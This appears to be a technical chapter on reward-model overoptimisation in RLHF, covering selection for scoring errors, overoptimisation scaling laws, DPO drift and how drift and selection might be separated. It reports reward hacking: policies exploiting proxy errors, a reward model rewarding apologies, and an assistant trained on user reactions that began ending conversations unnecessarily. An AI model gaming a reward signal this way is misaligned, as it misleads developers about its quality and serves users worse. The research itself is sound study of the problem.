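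The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √(1 + s²). With independent normal variables, a response with score S has an expected quality of S / (1 + s²), so the expected true gain is 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
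| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

This reward model is unbiased, since its average error on a randomly chosen response is zero. The overstatement of 7.14 comes entirely from choosing the response with the highest score. A second reward model with equally large but independent errors would give that response an average score of 0.79, so developers could detect the overstatement by rescoring the response with a model that wasn't used to choose it.

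With an error of 3, choosing the best of 10,000 responses instead of 100 raises the chosen response's true quality to 1.22 and the score's overstatement of that quality to 10.96. The score becomes a worse guide to progress, but the chosen response still improves. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a paper on using more computation to judge responses, also treats a score as quality plus error, and argues that a better evaluator helps little with only one or two candidates.

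Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers perfectly, but one answer in a thousand uses an odd format that it scores above everything else, and those answers have a true quality of −2. The highest-scoring response then has an expected quality of 1.50 when chosen from 10 responses, 2.08 from 100, and −0.07 from 1,000. Choosing from a few responses raises quality because the odd format is rarely among them, but with 10,000 it almost always appears and wins.

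### Tuning a search system on a fixed collection

The strongest objection to treating RLHF as a special case is that search researchers also select by score. A team may try many versions of a system on the same 50 queries and publish the one that scores highest. If 100 versions are equally good, and each one's measured mean AP has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring version will look about 0.025 better than it is.

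Tuning a retrieval system against relevance judgments pulls it back towards the pool, because unjudged documents earn no credit and replacing a known relevant document with an unjudged one lowers the score. A team can still exploit an assessor's mistakes about judged documents, but the number of those mistakes is limited. A policy, by contrast, can write a response unlike any that people have judged and receive a higher reward than any labelled response.

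Training can also apply far more selection than retrieval. If a collection's errors are normally distributed, the top score among m versions overstates that version's quality by at most √(2 log m) standard deviations of the error on average, or 3.7 for a thousand versions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a similar inequality to bound how much true reward a policy can gain. Applied to errors, it implies that a policy with a KL divergence of K from the initial one can select errors averaging at most √(2K) standard deviations. At a KL of 200, where the first-round policies in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues collapsed, the limit is 20 standard deviations. The limit for a search team is much lower, although real policies may stay well below theirs.

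Tuning on fixed labels has still caused problems in retrieval. Some systems trained on MS MARCO's sparse labels learned to favour documents from the old collection, and Parry and colleagues suspected that some commercial language models had become fitted to the opinions of the 2019 assessors. The zero rule prevents neither problem, because both involve patterns in judged documents.

Search evaluation is safer mainly because of its rule for scoring unjudged documents. That protection also disappears if a language model labels those documents, since developers can then build a run that exploits the labels, like the one Clarke and Dietz described.

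### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as a policy is optimised. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold model in place of people. The experiment had four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy and have the gold model label 100,000 of them, always preferring the response it scores higher.
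2. Train proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs.
3. Optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.
4. Track both the proxy's score and the gold score as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

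best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constant α mostly describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

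The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses (a KL of about 6), and it also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses (a KL of about 10).

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from proxy size. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly postponed the decline rather than speeding up the early gains.

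More labels helped too, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the original set gave none.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the related argument that methods that change a model's weights, select among its outputs or revise its prompts cannot be ranked by vulnerability using distance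 alone.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores partly to selection for noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the example with normal errors. They think the gold score then falls mainly because the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds with fresh labels would add βd log k to the final gold score. Fresh labels would then reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses but not the selection for noise.

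### The same curve without a reward model

DPO trains a policy directly on labelled pairs, without having it write new responses for a reward model to score. If overoptimisation required a policy to search for high-scoring responses, DPO should avoid it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policies trained directly on preference labels can get worse as they drift. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of regularisation for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With weak regularisation, the policies often performed best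 after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Among models of the same size, accuracy on preference pairs had no clear relation to the win rate. The decline remained after correcting for length, so the policies were not just learning to write longer summaries.

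The cause is the same as in the earlier example with three possible responses, where DPO moved probability to the response nobody had judged. Conflicting labels can make this worse. If one label marks the first response as better and another marks the second as better, the DPO loss is lowest when the new policy gives the two equal probability. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them half the probability or gives nearly all of it to the third.

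So a policy can deteriorate without searching for errors in a reward model's scores.

### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. In their simplified model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and labels give no information about responses outside the dataset. Moving the policy further helps only until K reaches about log M, because the labels cannot identify any better responses.

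According to the formula, raising the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the maximum gain by only about 25%, so collecting more of the same labels is a slow way to make further optimisation safe. The theory also includes the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If that share is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a KL of only about 6.4, compared with 13.3 if every response is relevant to every prompt.

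The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The trend also held when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. However, the team selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, and no people judged the results.

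*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also limits the earlier findings. It used online DPO to train creative-writing policies with judges that wrote a verdict either immediately or after reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

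With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best at the end, around step 460. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, but the two results could both be true because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL rather than by training step.

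Weaker regularisation did not cause an earlier decline in these experiments. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The KL recorded at those peaks was below 1, so the policies may still have been on the rising part of the curve. The result is a reason to doubt that more drift is always worse.

The gold model may also have missed a serious fault. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. A judge that sees one pair of stories at a time cannot detect repetition across prompts. When a different language model compared the policies' best outputs, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage.

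### When people supply the score

Experiments with a gold model measure how far one model departs from another. They do not account for mistakes in the human labels themselves, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test with real users of a chat assistant. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction, then trained two versions of the policy, one with a moderate weight on that reward and one with a large weight. In a live comparison, the moderate-weight version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the original, and the large-weight version received 28% more. However, the team read the conversations and found that the large-weight version had begun to end them unnecessarily.

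This differs from the decline in a gold score because the reward model correctly predicted that the reactions would increase. Training increased them in a way the developers did not want, and a second reward model trained on the same reactions might well have given that behavior a high score.

The features can be as simple as an apology. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That might cause little trouble in a dataset where apologies are occasional, but a policy can add one to every answer.

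### Separating drift from selection

Drift and selection usually happen together, since training moves the policy by favouring high scores, but they are separate causes of error. As the policy drifts, the reward model scores more text unlike its training data, whether the scores are high or low. Even among responses similar to that data, selecting for high scores favours those the model overrates.

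Best-of-n sampling comes close to testing selection alone. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the initial policy wrote both the labelled responses and all the candidates, yet the gold score still fell once n was large enough. The test doesn't fully isolate selection, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates may be a kind of response that the labels barely cover.

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on translated summaries, which were unfamiliar text but had not been selected for their scores. The reward model was still less accurate on them. Unfamiliar text can therefore reduce accuracy even without selection, although translation is unlike the changes that policy training usually makes.

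Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, distinguished between distance and a lack of labels. They trained a model to predict the next token in the labelled responses, then used it to find tokens in the policy's responses that the labelled data did not support. They counted a response as supported if it had no such tokens. They then paired each response from training with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the same one.

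The proxy was right on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued. The team then gave unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training without penalising supported ones. With this change, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where the scores of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall.

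This is good evidence that a policy can move far from its starting point without harm if its responses stay within the range the labels cover. It does not show that unfamiliarity caused the whole drop in accuracy, because training against the proxy produced the responses outside that range and may have favored ones the proxy overrated.

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimisation as a result of drift, but much of their method's improvement came from changing the KL penalty, so their results don't show how much drift contributes to overoptimisation.

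In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the reward model used in training came to give the policy higher scores than a second reward model did. The policy had drifted equally far from both models' training data, so drift alone does little to explain the gap. The gap measures one part of the selection effect, which is selection for errors that only the first model makes. Training also selects for errors that both models share, which the gap doesn't include, so the full effect was probably larger.

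A more direct test would train two policies to the same KL divergence, each against a different reward model, and have people label responses from both. If a reward model were less accurate on the policy trained against it than on the other policy, selection would be the likely cause. If it were equally inaccurate on both, the cause would be drift or an error shared by both reward models.

### When training does little extra harm

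A policy that moves only a little can select for errors only to a limited extent. If the errors are normally distributed, the average overstatement at a KL of 2 is at most two standard deviations, the same ceiling as for choosing the best of about seven search systems. In that case RLHF need not be much worse than ordinary tuning on a test collection. Errors concentrated in a rare kind of response are more dangerous, because even a modest KL can make such responses common.

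Some drift may even make the reward model's task easier. If training removes garbled or off-topic answers, comparing the new policy with the old one mostly means distinguishing sensible answers from bad ones. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 was far more accurate on pairs of answers that differed clearly than on close pairs.

That advantage probably fades as training continues. Comparisons between two responses from the same improved policy are harder to judge, as Anthropic's team found with its weekly policies. The policy then has to learn from small differences in score, which the same amount of error can more easily reverse.
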